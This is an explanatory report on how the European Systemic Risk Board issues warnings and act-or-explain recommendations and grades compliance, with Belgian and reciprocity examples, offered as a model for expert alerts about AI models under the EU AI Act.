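# European Systemic Risk Board warnings and act-or-explain recommendations as a model for expert alerts about AI models

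## Background: a board that can warn but cannot order

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the European Union body that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It is based in Frankfurt, and central bankers hold most of its votes. When the board finds a serious danger, it can issue warnings and recommendations. In a recommendation, it asks named authorities to take specific action, and they must report what they did or justify doing nothing. The board cannot order anyone to act, and national authorities hold most of the power to change how much banks may lend and to whom.

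The EU's AI Act created a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence in 2024. A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model but has no power over the model or its developer. In both fields, experts may see a danger they lack the power to remove, which raises the question of what makes those with power respond.

### Systemic risk and the tools against it

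The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which founded the ESRB, defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption in the financial system that could do serious harm to the real economy and to the EU's internal market. A bank can fail without causing such harm, but the danger arises when many institutions have made the same bet.

Housing is the usual example. Suppose banks in one country used to lend 80% of a home's price and now lend 95%. More buyers can bid, so prices rise. Higher prices make last year's loans look safe, so banks lend still more, and each bank's books look healthy. Then unemployment rises and house prices fall by 20%. A family that borrowed €190,000 to buy a €200,000 flat now owes €30,000 more than the flat is worth. One bank with a few such loans can absorb the loss, but if every bank holds thousands of them, they all cut lending at once, households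 spend less, builders go bankrupt, and their employees fall behind on their own mortgages.

Frank Dierick of the ESRB's Secretariat found in *Residential and commercial real estate data markets and financial stability* that 12 of the then 28 EU countries had suffered a financial crisis connected with real estate since the 1970s, some of them more than once. When he took the figures in 2016, mortgages made up between 40% and 90% of household lending, depending on the country.

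Ordinary bank supervision can miss the build-up of risk because it examines firms one at a time. Macroprudential policy protects the financial system as a whole rather than single firms. In *Cutting through the noise*, the ESRB's chair, Lagarde (2025), said this policy is needed because only a view of the whole system shows how risks spread from one institution to another.

Authorities have two main kinds of tools against a housing boom, capital buffers and borrower-based measures. A capital buffer is extra loss-absorbing capital that authorities require banks to hold against a risk. A bank that funds €100 of loans with €6 of its shareholders' money is insolvent once its losses pass €6, and a €2 buffer raises that threshold to €8. Borrower-based measures limit mortgage lending according to the borrower's income, the borrower's debt or the home's value. With a cap at 80% of the home's value,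 the family above could have borrowed only €160,000, and the home would still have been worth just enough to cover the loan after prices fell.

According to Dierick, capital requirements are probably better at helping banks survive a bust, while limits on borrowers do more to restrain the boom, and countries usually combine several measures. It is also harder to win public support for limits on borrowers. They stop particular households from buying particular homes, at a time when prices are rising and lending looks safe, in return for protection from a crisis that may never come. Dierick notes that housing is politically sensitive and that policymakers who must adjust their tools over the cycle risk a bias towards inaction. An authority can therefore know about the danger and have the right tool, but not use it.

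### Why the EU created the ESRB

Several bodies were looking for systemic risks before the 2008 crisis, and the IIEA, a Dublin think tank, names the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Central Bank (ECB) among those that issued warnings. *Can Soft Law Bodies be Effective?*, by the law professors Ferran and Alexander (2011), cites two explanations of why so little followed. IMF reviewers found that the warnings had been too vague and not dire enough to move policymakers. Wilkinson, Spong and Christensson, in a 2010 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that regular financial stability reports had been useful for identifying risks, but that regulators and financial institutions had not responded vigorously enough. Better analysis would fix vague warnings, but it would not make regulators and institutions act on clear ones.

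In November 2008 the European Commission asked a group of experts under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the IMF, to propose reforms to financial supervision. The de Larosière Group's report, published the following February, proposed a council of central bankers that would pool information from every part of finance and issue graded risk warnings, with "mandatory follow up" by the authorities concerned. If a national supervisor responded poorly, the council would discuss the matter with it, then report to the chair of the Economic and Financial Committee, a body of senior EU and national officials, with a view to further action against the supervisor.

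The Commission turned the plan into a legislative proposal in September 2009, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, adopted the founding regulation in November 2010. In its recitals, lawmakers complained that responsibility for system-wide analysis was scattered among authorities at different levels, and that no mechanism ensured anyone followed up warnings and turned them into action. The new board began work in early 2011. Its mandate covers the whole financial system, including banks, insurers, funds, markets and payment infrastructure. The regulation is less strict than the group's plan. The ESRB can tell the Council that an authority has responded badly, but it cannot punish the authority.

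Decisions belong to the General Board, which meets at least four times a year. According to the ESRB's *General Board* page, its voting members are:

- the President and Vice-President of the ECB;
- the governors of the national central banks, or in some countries a representative of another authority that leads on financial stability;
- one representative of the European Commission;
- the heads of the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets;
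- the chair and two vice-chairs of the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, and the chair of its Advisory Technical Committee.

In a Union of 27 countries, that comes to 37 votes. Central bankers can hold 29 of them, enough to carry any decision on their own. National supervisors attend without a vote, as do several EU officials and representatives of Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. No member may hold a post in the financial industry, and since 2019 none may hold one in a member country's central government.

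The President of the ECB, currently Christine Lagarde, chairs the board. The founding regulation set this arrangement for only the first five years, after which it continued on an interim basis until a 2019 amendment made it permanent. In the amendment's recitals, which the legislative tracker EU Monitor reproduces, lawmakers credited the ECB's President with giving the ESRB "authority and credibility". Because the board has no formal powers, much of its influence comes from its chair's position at the ECB.

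The Commission wanted central banks in the majority because most of them already had some responsibility for financial stability and the expertise that goes with it. Ferran and Alexander were concerned that finance ministries, which pay for bank rescues, have little voice on the board, and that people who have spent their careers inside a system may be slow to question it. They also worried about the board's size, counting 65 members compared with 15 on the equivalent American council.

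### Why the board cannot give orders

The Commission never proposed binding powers for the board. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) describes a "reputational" body that would influence policymakers through its moral authority, and justifies this choice by the wide scope and sensitivity of the body's work. That reason is weak on its own, since central banks also do sensitive work and regularly give orders. Two stronger constraints also shaped the choice.

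One was the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice has interpreted them since *Meroni*, a case from the 1950s. According to Ferran and Alexander, EU lawmakers may not let an agency adopt general legislation, or make decisions that require it to arbitrate between conflicting public interests, exercise political discretion or make complex economic assessments. An order to tighten mortgage lending would involve all three, because someone would have to judge whether house prices have risen too far and decide how much first-time buyers should give up for stability. Some scholars think this reading of the treaties is too strict. In Ferran and Alexander's analysis, the ESRB stays "just on the right side of the constitutional line" because it only warns and recommends.

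National control was the other constraint. Member countries had agreed to coordinate better but not to hand frontline supervision to Europe. The de Larosière Group wanted national supervisors to keep the daily work and most of their powers. Differences between housing markets give this position some merit. Dierick reports that the average mortgage term is more than 40 years in Sweden and 15 in Hungary, and that taxes and the share of people who rent also vary widely. A single lending limit for the whole Union would therefore suit few countries. New EU banking rules gave national authorities a common set of capital tools in 2014, but did not cover borrower-based measures.

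That left soft law. The standard definition in EU scholarship, which Ferran and Alexander quote, comes from the lawyer Linda Senden. She defines soft law as rules of conduct that have no binding force but may have indirect legal effects, and that aim to have practical effects. An example of an indirect legal effect comes from *Grimaldi*, a 1980s case in which the Court of Justice held that national judges must take the Commission's non-binding recommendations into account when they decide disputes.

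People disagreed from the start about whether this would be enough. A committee of the British House of Commons warned that the board could become a "toothless talking shop". Ferran and Alexander were more hopeful. International finance already ran largely on standards that no court could enforce, and peer review, published assessments and the fear of a bad reputation in the markets led countries to follow many of them. They conceded that such pressure works least well on powerful countries, which seldom need anyone's money or approval. They also noted that the more a body without formal powers gets its way, the more reason there is to ask who holds it to account. Dierick has since reported very high compliance with the ESRB's requests, and attributes it to the board's composition, the possibility of publication and the duty to act or explain. This is an insider's assessment, and complying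 with a request does not necessarily reduce the risk.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the ESRB, which looks for danger in the links between many firms, each of which may be sound. In the Act, the risk comes from what a single model can do. The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models* page defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The most capable of these are classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and their providers have extra safety duties. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that this risk is specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities" and that lawmakers wanted stricter controls because the harm could be large.

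The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and pay fines. These powers far exceed the ESRB's. But the office has to know which models to examine, and the Act sorts them mainly by the computation used in training. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the result, but according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite its training computation.

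A threshold of this kind is easy to apply, and a developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed it. But it measures the computation used to train a model, and the danger depends on the model's capabilities. Suppose a hazardous capability takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year. In two years a developer could produce the same capability with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold, and no presumption would apply. The legal standard for high-impact capabilities also changes over time. Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* page defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, while the threshold set by lawmakers stays fixed.

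The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes the threshold for systemic risk as an initial one. It says the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with benchmarks and other measures of capability. The AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society. The Commission may also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. To decide, the Commission weighs criteria such as the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles. No formula combines these criteria, so the decision requires judgment. The Commission can make it on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned notice from the scientific panel.

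## Warnings and recommendations as two legal acts

The ESRB's powers come from its founding regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which EU lawmakers have amended twice. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2176 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) rewrote parts of the rules on warnings and recommendations, and according to the legislative tracker Parltrack it took effect on 30 December 2019. A 2025 amendment on data sharing did not change those rules. The current law is the consolidated text of the 2010 regulation.

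Article 3(2) gives the ESRB ten tasks. The board collects information and decides which systemic risks matter most. It issues warnings when it deems a risk significant, recommends remedial action, and monitors what happens afterwards. If it thinks an emergency may arise, it sends the Council a confidential warning. Most of the other tasks concern cooperation with EU and international bodies, but the last covers related work that other EU laws assign to the board. The ESRB (2025) counted about 90 such assignments and proposed ending or reducing its part in around 30 of them. Some lead to recommendations that don't begin with a danger the board itself found. For example, a country that introduces a capital buffer against systemic risk may ask the ESRB to recommend that other countries recognise it, so that their banks face the same requirement when they lend in that country.

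### How the two acts differ

Article 16 of the regulation requires the board to issue a warning when it identifies a significant risk to financial stability, but a recommendation only "where appropriate". The board itself decides whether a risk is significant, which weakens the obligation to warn.

The board uses a warning to describe a danger and a recommendation to ask for remedial action, which can include new legislation. When it makes a recommendation, it must set a timeline for the response. It can do so without first issuing a public warning. It made a recommendation on money market funds in December 2012, but the earliest warning listed on the ESRB's *Warnings* page is from 2016.

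The board's warnings often contain some advice. In a general warning of September 2022, it called for more resilience in the financial sector, and in 2026 it wanted authorities to reflect the risks of frontier AI models in their supervisory work. The legal basis is a better guide than the content to whether a text is a warning or a recommendation, since either of these could be read as a mild recommendation. *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) cites Article 3(2)(c), which covers warnings, along with Articles 16 and 18, but it does not cite Article 17, which contains the duty to act or explain.

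Under Article 17, the addressee of a recommendation may decline to follow it, but must report what it did in response and "substantiate any inaction". The report goes to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB.

This duty applies only to recommendations, so the addressee of a warning does not have to respond. A recital in the European Union's original 2010 text makes this slightly less clear. Lawmakers wrote that the ESRB should monitor compliance with both warnings and recommendations, "based on reports from addressees". In the next sentence, however, they expected only the addressees of recommendations to act or justify inaction, and Article 17 follows that narrower version. The ESRB must therefore keep track of what happens after a warning without any right to an explanation. Article 15 does require national supervisors, central banks and statistics offices to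 give it the information it needs for its tasks. After a warning about mortgages, it could obtain figures on new lending and see whether standards had tightened, but nobody would have to explain why if they had not.

| | Warning | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The board finds a significant systemic risk | The board also considers remedial action appropriate, or another EU law provides for a recommendation |
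| Content | A description of the risk, sometimes with general advice | Remedial action, including legislation where appropriate |
| Deadline | None required | Required |
| Duty to reply | None | Report action or justify inaction |
| Votes needed | Simple majority of voting members present | Two thirds of votes cast |

### Who can receive a warning or recommendation

Article 16(2) lists the possible addressees of both acts:

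- the European Union itself;
- one or more member countries;
- the three European supervisory authorities;
- national supervisors;
- national authorities responsible for macroprudential measures;
- the ECB, for its work in bank supervision;
- national resolution authorities, which deal with failing banks, and the Single Resolution Board, their EU counterpart.

The Commission can also receive a recommendation if it concerns EU legislation.

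In 2019, lawmakers added the macroprudential authorities, the ECB and the resolution bodies to the list of addressees. By then the banking union had moved important powers over banks to the ECB and the Single Resolution Board, and the old list did not reflect this change. The ECB is listed only for its supervisory role, not for setting interest rates.

No bank or other company is on the list. The words "in particular" before the list suggest that the board could write to others, but under Article 17 only the listed addressees must reply. If the board sent a recommendation to a software company whose products most European banks use, the company could ignore it without breaking any rule in the regulation. To reach the company, the board would have to ask a supervisor or the Commission to act.

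When the board sends a warning or recommendation to its addressees, it must also send copies to the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the three European supervisory authorities. Before 2019 the Parliament was not on this list, and the supervisory authorities received copies only of acts directed at national supervisors. The European Union said it made the change to strengthen "democratic control and transparency". The rule also covers confidential acts, for which the board can require a confidentiality agreement. An addressee therefore cannot keep even a confidential warning secret from these institutions, although they may be unable to discuss it.

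### How the board votes

Each voting member of the General Board has one vote, whatever the size of the member's country. Under Article 10, the Board normally decides by a simple majority of the voting members present, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. That majority is enough to issue a warning, but adopting a recommendation or publishing either act requires two thirds of the votes cast.

With all 37 voting members present and voting, 19 can adopt a warning and 25 can adopt a recommendation. A normal meeting needs a quorum of two thirds, or 25 members. If only 25 attend, 13 can adopt a warning and 17 can adopt a recommendation. If too few members attend, the chair may call an extraordinary meeting with a quorum of one third, or 13 members, at which seven could adopt a warning. They could not publish it, because deciding to publish always requires the two-thirds quorum.

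Abstentions also affect the two majorities differently, if an abstention does not count as a vote cast. Suppose all 37 members attend, 15 vote in favour, 5 vote against and 17 abstain. A recommendation would pass with three quarters of the votes cast, but a warning would fail because 15 is less than half of those present. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this, and it would matter only if a large part of the board abstained.

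The recitals contain no reason for the higher threshold. Lawmakers may have wanted broad agreement before the board issued a recommendation because it creates work for its addressees and puts their policy choices under review. When the board is divided, nineteen members can warn a country in private, but a public warning or a recommendation, which requires an answer, needs six more votes.

### When addressees vote on the act

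Voters from bodies or countries that the board can address warnings and recommendations to hold 33 of its 37 votes. The chairs and vice-chairs of the advisory committees hold the other four. When the board published its AI warning in July 2026, Sveriges Riksbank noted in *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system* (2026) that it and the Swedish financial supervisor were members of the board. The warning's addressees included Sweden and every other member country.

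Article 7 requires members to act impartially and solely in the interest of the Union as a whole. They may not take instructions from any government or other body. But the regulation does not require members to recuse themselves when the board votes on an act about their own institution or country.

This matters more when there are more addressees. If the board wants to warn one country about its mortgages, that country's governor cannot block the warning with a single vote. The governor can still argue about the evidence and wording before the vote, and other governors may hesitate if they expect to be next. If a recommendation goes to all 27 countries, the national members hold more than the two thirds of votes needed to adopt it, and 13 votes against are enough to block it, so the board will find it hard to adopt one that many central banks dislike.

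There is also an advantage, because a governor who helped write a recommendation knows the reasons for it and will find it awkward to dismiss later. This advantage is smaller where a finance ministry or a parliament controls the tool. Ministers cannot sit on the board, so a governor who voted for a limit on mortgages may have to persuade a minister who had no part in the decision.

### What happens after a recommendation

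Suppose the ESRB recommends that a national authority cap mortgages at 80% of a home's value by the end of June. The authority sets a cap of 95% and writes that a lower one would shut out young buyers. Under Article 17, it must send this reply to the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB. The ESRB then forwards the reply to the European supervisory authorities where relevant. Before 2019, authorities had to send such replies only to the Council and the ESRB.

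The ESRB then decides whether the authority followed the recommendation and, if not, whether it gave an adequate justification. It decides this by simple majority, because Article 10 requires a two-thirds majority only for adopting recommendations and for publication. The board therefore needs fewer votes to find that an authority has fallen short than it needed to adopt the recommendation. The authority's own governor can take part in this vote too.

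The regulation sets no deadline for the decision, and the process can be slow. The ESRB published a recommendation on capital buffers for lending to countries outside the EU in December 2015 and a summary report on compliance in May 2022. A lag of more than six years may be tolerable for a technical rule about buffers, but a housing boom could begin and end in that time.

Under Article 17(2), the ESRB must inform the authority, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant European supervisory authorities, under strict confidentiality, if it decides that the authority did not follow the recommendation "or" failed to justify its inaction. Read literally, this includes an authority that justified its inaction well, which would make the option to explain almost pointless. The 2010 recital suggests a more sensible reading, in which the ESRB gives notice only if it considers the response inadequate.

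A hearing may follow, but only if the recommendation was public. The Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present the decision, and the addressee may ask to join an exchange of views. Article 17 does not let the Parliament summon the addressee. In the mortgage example, the President of the ECB, as the ESRB's chair, could explain the board's criticism to members of the Parliament without the authority that rejected the cap being there.

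The procedure ends there, with no fine for an authority that refuses to act. The recommendation is soft law, but the duty to reply is in an EU regulation, which is binding and applies directly in every member country. An authority can lawfully reject the mortgage cap if it explains why, even if its reasons are poor, but it breaks the law if it sends no reply. In principle, the Commission could take a country to the Court of Justice for refusing to answer, as it can for other breaches of EU law, but the ESRB's regulation has no special procedure for such a case. The duty therefore secures an answer at best, and any pressure to change policy has to come from the people who read the answer.

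### Two hard cases

Under Article 16(2), a general warning has addressees, and "general" refers to the warning's subject. The ESRB addressed its 2022 warning to the Union and national supervisors, and its 2026 warning to all EU institutions and member countries. The addressees did not have to reply to either warning, and this would also have been true if the ESRB had named a single country.

If the board issued a recommendation to the same addressees, each supervisor and each country would have to reply. It is less clear who would reply for "the Union", because the regulation does not assign the job to any institution. The 2010 version required replies only from the Commission, member countries and supervisory authorities. The 2019 amendment extended the duty to every addressee on the list, including the Union as a whole.

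Addressees sometimes answer warnings. According to the ESRB, countries that received housing warnings in 2016, 2019 and 2021 had a period in which to respond, and the board published the responses it received. Article 18 gives the addressee of a public warning a right to publish its views, but a country that did not respond would have broken no rule, whereas act or explain requires a reply.

The confidential emergency warning is harder to classify. Under Article 3(2)(e), when the ESRB determines that an emergency may arise, it sends the Council this warning with an assessment of the situation. The Council then considers whether to declare an emergency in a decision addressed to the three European supervisory authorities. A declaration lets those authorities give binding orders to national supervisors.

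The ESRB can also send a confidential warning to the Council, which is not among the addressees in Article 16(2), and the duty to act or explain in Article 17 does not apply. The ESRB sets no deadline and has no right to an explanation if the Council does nothing. The 2010 recitals say that the Council should assess the need for a decision, but do not require it to report back. A simple majority of the board is enough to issue the warning, since it is neither a recommendation nor public. The list of public warnings does not show whether the board has ever sent one to the Council.

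The duty to reply thus depends on the type of act, not on how serious the danger is. Addressees must answer a recommendation on data collection but not a warning that markets may be about to collapse. This makes some sense, because in an emergency the Council needs to decide within hours or days, and a written justification months later would be of little use. The emergency warning also goes to a body that can trigger binding powers, whereas an ordinary warning may reach authorities that do not intend to use theirs.

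### The colour scale

The de Larosière Group had wanted the board's warnings to be graded. In Article 16(4), lawmakers told the ESRB to work with the European and national supervisors on a colour-coded system for different levels of risk. Once the criteria for the system existed, the board was to indicate the risk category in its warnings and recommendations, where appropriate. Lawmakers set no deadline for the criteria, and the board did not have to indicate a category until it had them.

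No entry on the ESRB's page of public warnings shows a colour, and it is unclear whether the board ever settled the criteria. The board does grade some risks in words. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the General Board rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June 2026, up from "elevated" in March. A supervisor can see from this that the board became more worried within three months. A common scale on every warning would also have let the supervisor compare the danger with the housing risks of 2016 or the market risks of 2022.

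## What counts as an adequate explanation

EU law requires the addressee of a recommendation to justify inaction but does not define an adequate justification, so the ESRB wrote its own tests. It issued a handbook on the subject in July 2013. According to MLex's *Handbook on the follow-up to ESRB recommendations* (2013), the ESRB planned to publish its assessments to give its recommendations more force. The ESRB (2016) revised the procedure in its *Handbook on the assessment of compliance with ESRB recommendations*, which its assessors were still using in 2024.

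### From reply to grade

Addressees report on themselves using an ESRB template, although assessors may also draw on other information. *Follow-up to the Recommendation ESRB/2019/7 on medium-term vulnerabilities* (2021) is a completed template from De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank. It has boxes for the actions taken, their dates, evidence on each criterion in the recommendation, and reasons for any inaction or delay. The addressee also proposes its own grade, and the Dutch central bank proposed the top one. It had required banks to hold about €5 billion more capital against mortgages, but had postponed the measure from autumn 2020 to January 2022 because of the pandemic.

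An assessment team of staff from the ESRB's member institutions, mainly central banks and supervisors, then reads the replies. The ESRB's Advisory Technical Committee, which represents the same institutions, approves the team and appoints its chair. Under the Handbook, the people who drafted a recommendation should ideally also assess compliance with it. They know the purpose of each sentence, but they may be reluctant to accept that they made a mistake.

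The team sets implementation standards for each part of the recommendation, defining what an addressee must have done to earn each grade. The recommendation should already contain general criteria and weights, but the team can write the detailed standards after a first reading of the replies. This lets the team deal with situations that the drafters did not foresee, but it also lets the team fit the standards to the replies. The problem is smaller in later rounds if the new team keeps the old criteria, as the team that assessed reciprocity in 2024 did.

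At least two assessors examine each addressee, and if there are enough people, others check that the grades are consistent across countries. Any addressee that would receive one of the lower grades, or whose explanation the team finds insufficient, can supply more information before the grade is final. The Handbook does not require this dialogue with addressees about to receive a high grade, so the process is more likely to correct harsh grades than generous ones.

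The Advisory Technical Committee comments on the draft, and the General Board approves the result, including the implementation standards. An addressee that still disagrees may ask for an annex recording its objection. If the recommendation was public, the ESRB publishes a summary of the assessment.

### The grades and the arithmetic

The Handbook has five grades for action and two for inaction, each with a numerical score.

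| Grade | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | The addressee meets all the requirements | 1 |
| Largely compliant | It meets almost all of them, and only negligible ones remain | 0.75 |
| Partially compliant | It meets the most important ones, but shortcomings weaken the result | 0.5 |
| Materially non-compliant | It meets some requirements, but leaves a significant deficiency | 0.25 |
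| Non-compliant | It meets almost none, even if it has taken some steps | 0 |
| Inaction sufficiently explained | It did not act, but gave a complete and well-reasoned explanation | 1 |
| Inaction insufficiently explained | It did not act, and its reasons do not justify this | 0 |

A good explanation counts as much as full compliance. An addressee may only need to show that the risk does not affect it. Action can receive any of five grades, but an explanation can only pass or fail, so assessors must pass or fail even a partly convincing one.

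A single ESRB recommendation often contains several lettered recommendations, which may have numbered parts. Assessors grade each part, convert the grades into scores and take a weighted average for each letter. A second weighted average, across the letters, gives the overall score:

overall score = sum of (weight of each lettered recommendation × its score)

They then turn this number back into a grade. A score of at least 0.9 is fully compliant, 0.65 to 0.9 largely compliant, 0.4 to 0.65 partially compliant, 0.15 to 0.4 materially non-compliant, and anything lower non-compliant. Assessors can adjust the score. The 2024 reciprocity team, for instance, allowed itself to do so when a score depended mostly on an unimportant measure, but found no case that needed it.

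### A worked example from Belgium

In June 2019 the ESRB recommended that Belgium introduce legally binding borrower-based measures. It was worried about new mortgages that households might be unable to repay in a downturn, and about losses for lenders if borrowers defaulted and house prices then fell. The recommendation had only one part, labelled A, so the calculation is short.

That October, the National Bank of Belgium responded to the recommendation with a circular to banks and insurers, which applied from January 2020. It set different lending thresholds for first-time buyers, other owner-occupiers and landlords. Lenders could exceed the thresholds for a share of new loans, and could go further if they explained why, so the circular was itself an act-or-explain rule.

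For the substance of Belgium's response, the ESRB's *Implementation standards for country-specific Recommendations* (2023) set these conditions, here in shortened form:

- **Fully compliant:** legally binding measures that take account of the economic and financial cycle and are hard to circumvent.
- **Largely compliant:** borrower-based measures that largely match the authorities' own assessment of the risk.
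- **Partially compliant:** measures without a proper prior assessment, or measures that ignore its results.
- **Materially non-compliant:** an assessment, but no decision yet on measures.
- **Non-compliant:** no measures and no assessment, or known vulnerabilities that the authorities do not intend to address.
- **Inaction sufficiently explained:** no measures, but assessments clearly indicating that measures would be disproportionate at the time.
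- **Inaction insufficiently explained:** no measures, no assessment and no adequate justification.

Because the circular was not legally binding, Belgium could not earn the top grade for substance. The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023) records that, in 2021, too many loans to landlords still exceeded 80% of the property's value, even after allowing for the central bank's tolerance margin. But the share of new mortgages with high loan-to-value ratios had fallen considerably. The assessors considered this in line with the "spirit and the objectives" of the recommendation and graded the substance largely compliant.

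Substance counted for three quarters of the grade. Proportionality, meaning whether the response suited the size of the risk, counted for one eighth, as did complete and punctual reporting. Belgium was fully compliant on both. With the Handbook's scores, the calculation is:

(3/4 × 0.75) + (1/8 × 1) + (1/8 × 1) = 0.8125

This falls between 0.65 and 0.9, so Belgium was largely compliant overall.

If Belgium had only studied the problem and left the decision pending, its score for substance would have been 0.25. With full marks for proportionality and reporting, it would still have reached 0.4375 and been rated partially compliant. If it had taken no action but shown convincingly that limits would be disproportionate, it could have scored 1, more than it earned by reducing risky lending. That explanation would have had to be true, though, and Belgium would have struggled to make the case because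 the ESRB's own indicators showed a pronounced risk from Belgian house prices.

### Two cases of accepted inaction

The ESRB has accepted widespread inaction on its recommendations that countries apply one another's measures to their own banks, known as reciprocity. Without reciprocity, a foreign bank lending in Belgium through a branch, for example, could escape a Belgian capital requirement and take business from local banks.

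The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2024) covers nine such measures from seven countries and how 30 countries responded between July 2021 and June 2023. Sixteen of the 30 adopted none of the other countries' measures, and the assessors graded their inaction sufficiently explained because their banks had too little business in the countries concerned for it to matter. An authority that would rather not act cannot decide for itself how much business is too little. The country that introduced the measure proposes a threshold below which a bank's exposure is immaterial, and the ESRB bases the maximum it recommends on that proposal.

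The same team accepted inaction by the ECB, which can impose higher capital buffers than national authorities but had not done so in the period. The team's only stated reason was that the ECB had not used the power, which describes the inaction without explaining it. The team used the grade "not applicable" elsewhere, and it might have fit better here.

In another recommendation, on closing gaps in real estate data, the ESRB asked national authorities to monitor their housing markets, and to monitor buy-to-let separately if it was a significant source of risk. According to the ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2021), 23 of 31 authorities had no separate system for buy-to-let. They explained that the segment was too small to matter, and the assessors accepted this, although one of the 23 had not supplied enough information to support its claim. The ESRB told countries to reconsider if buy-to-let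 grew in importance and became much riskier.

These 23 authorities may not have needed an excuse, since the ESRB had asked for separate monitoring only where buy-to-let was a significant risk. Under its implementation standards, the team treated a well-supported finding that the risk was not significant as full compliance. In the report's conclusions, however, the team called this sufficiently explained inaction. Both grades score 1, so the choice did not affect the result.

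### Whether accepted inaction is a strength or an escape route

One reason to accept explanations is that the ESRB writes one text for about 30 countries and cannot know in advance where each part will be useful. If even a good explanation lowered its grade, an authority might write rules for loans that its banks hardly make, just to avoid the lower grade. Explanations can also improve later rules. In December 2025 the ESRB proposed making reciprocation mandatory for several measures where it is now voluntary, but only above materiality thresholds. Under that proposal, a country whose banks had little exposure would no longer need to explain why it had not acted, because the rule would exempt those banks.

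Critics can answer that the addressee knows its own market better than the assessors do and chooses what to report. A persuasive letter is also easier to produce than a new capital requirement, and it counts just as much toward the grade. Readers who look only at the overall grade may not learn that a country chose to explain, because that grade normally uses the labels for action, such as "fully compliant". All sixteen countries that adopted none of the measures were graded fully compliant overall.

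Poland's result shows how much can depend on one accepted explanation. It had full marks for assessing the cross-border effects of its own measures, which had a weight of 0.4. The assessors accepted its inaction on other countries' measures, also worth 0.4. It was only partially compliant on notifying the ESRB of its measures, worth 0.1, because it had sent one notification more than 60 days after the measure in question took effect. The last 0.1 did not apply to Poland, so the remaining weights have to be scaled up:

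(0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.94

That made Poland fully compliant. If the assessors had rejected its explanation, the score would have been 0.5, or partially compliant.

Still, the reciprocity case mostly supports accepting explanations, because a supervisor can add up its banks' loans in Belgium and compare the total with a threshold that someone else proposed. The assessors excused Finland from six measures because its banks' exposures were immaterial, but they rejected its reasons for applying a Norwegian capital buffer at 3.5% instead of 4.5%. Finland argued that the buffer might overlap with another requirement and that the full rate might be disproportionate for its banks. The assessors objected that the lower rate would give Finnish banks an advantage over their competitors in Norway. Finland received a lower grade on this part of the recommendation than countries that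 had adopted nothing, which is fair only if those countries really had almost nothing to cover. The ESRB (2026) gives some reason for caution, since it lists data availability and uneven application among the remaining problems with reciprocity.

The data-gaps case is weaker. The ESRB made that recommendation because authorities lacked good, comparable data, yet it let them rely at first on qualitative evidence that buy-to-let was unimportant. An authority that does not monitor a market separately may be slow to notice it growing, so the advice to reconsider later is less reassuring. The authority that had not supported its claim should also have received a lower grade under the team's own standards, but the report's conclusions list its inaction as sufficiently explained, along with that of the other 22.

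In both cases, the accepted reason was that a risk was too small in a particular country. No addressee had to persuade the ESRB that its assessment of the risk was wrong. Denmark came closer to challenging that assessment when it cited falling house prices and older safeguards to justify not acting on mortgage limits. The assessors replied that prices had fallen only after the period under review, and that the safeguards predated the recommendation. An addressee can thus use facts fairly easily to limit where a recommendation applies, but there is less evidence that it can use them to overturn the ESRB's assessment of the risk.

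### Peers grading peers

The assessors work for institutions that the ESRB also grades. In 2024 the seven members of the reciprocity team came from central banks and one financial supervisor, all in countries under assessment. The official named as the contact for the Dutch central bank's October 2021 reply had served on the team that produced the June 2021 report on real estate data. This isn't improper, since few people know the subject well, but an assessor has a reason to be lenient when they expect a colleague abroad to grade the assessor's own authority the next year.

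The ESRB's main safeguard is that nobody may grade their own country or institution. In the reciprocity assessment, a second assessor graded each addressee independently, and the two assessors had to resolve any differences. Published standards make it harder to treat two countries differently for the same conduct. These rules work well against favouritism towards a particular country but are less useful if everyone is lenient, because the second assessor, the technical committee and most of the General Board come from the same group of institutions. The Handbook allows external consultants only in exceptional circumstances. The team on real estate data did have a chair from the European Commission, which was not one of the national authorities being graded.

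Grades are high. All 30 countries in the 2024 reciprocity report were fully compliant, and all 31 authorities in the data-gaps report were fully or largely compliant. A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024) describes the same range of grades for a recommendation on capital buffers that vary with the credit cycle. Regulation Tomorrow's *ERSB summary compliance report on exchange and collection of information* (2026) also reports high compliance among all addressees of a recommendation on sharing information about bank branches. These grades could result from lenient assessors, easy recommendations, or authorities that did what the ESRB asked.

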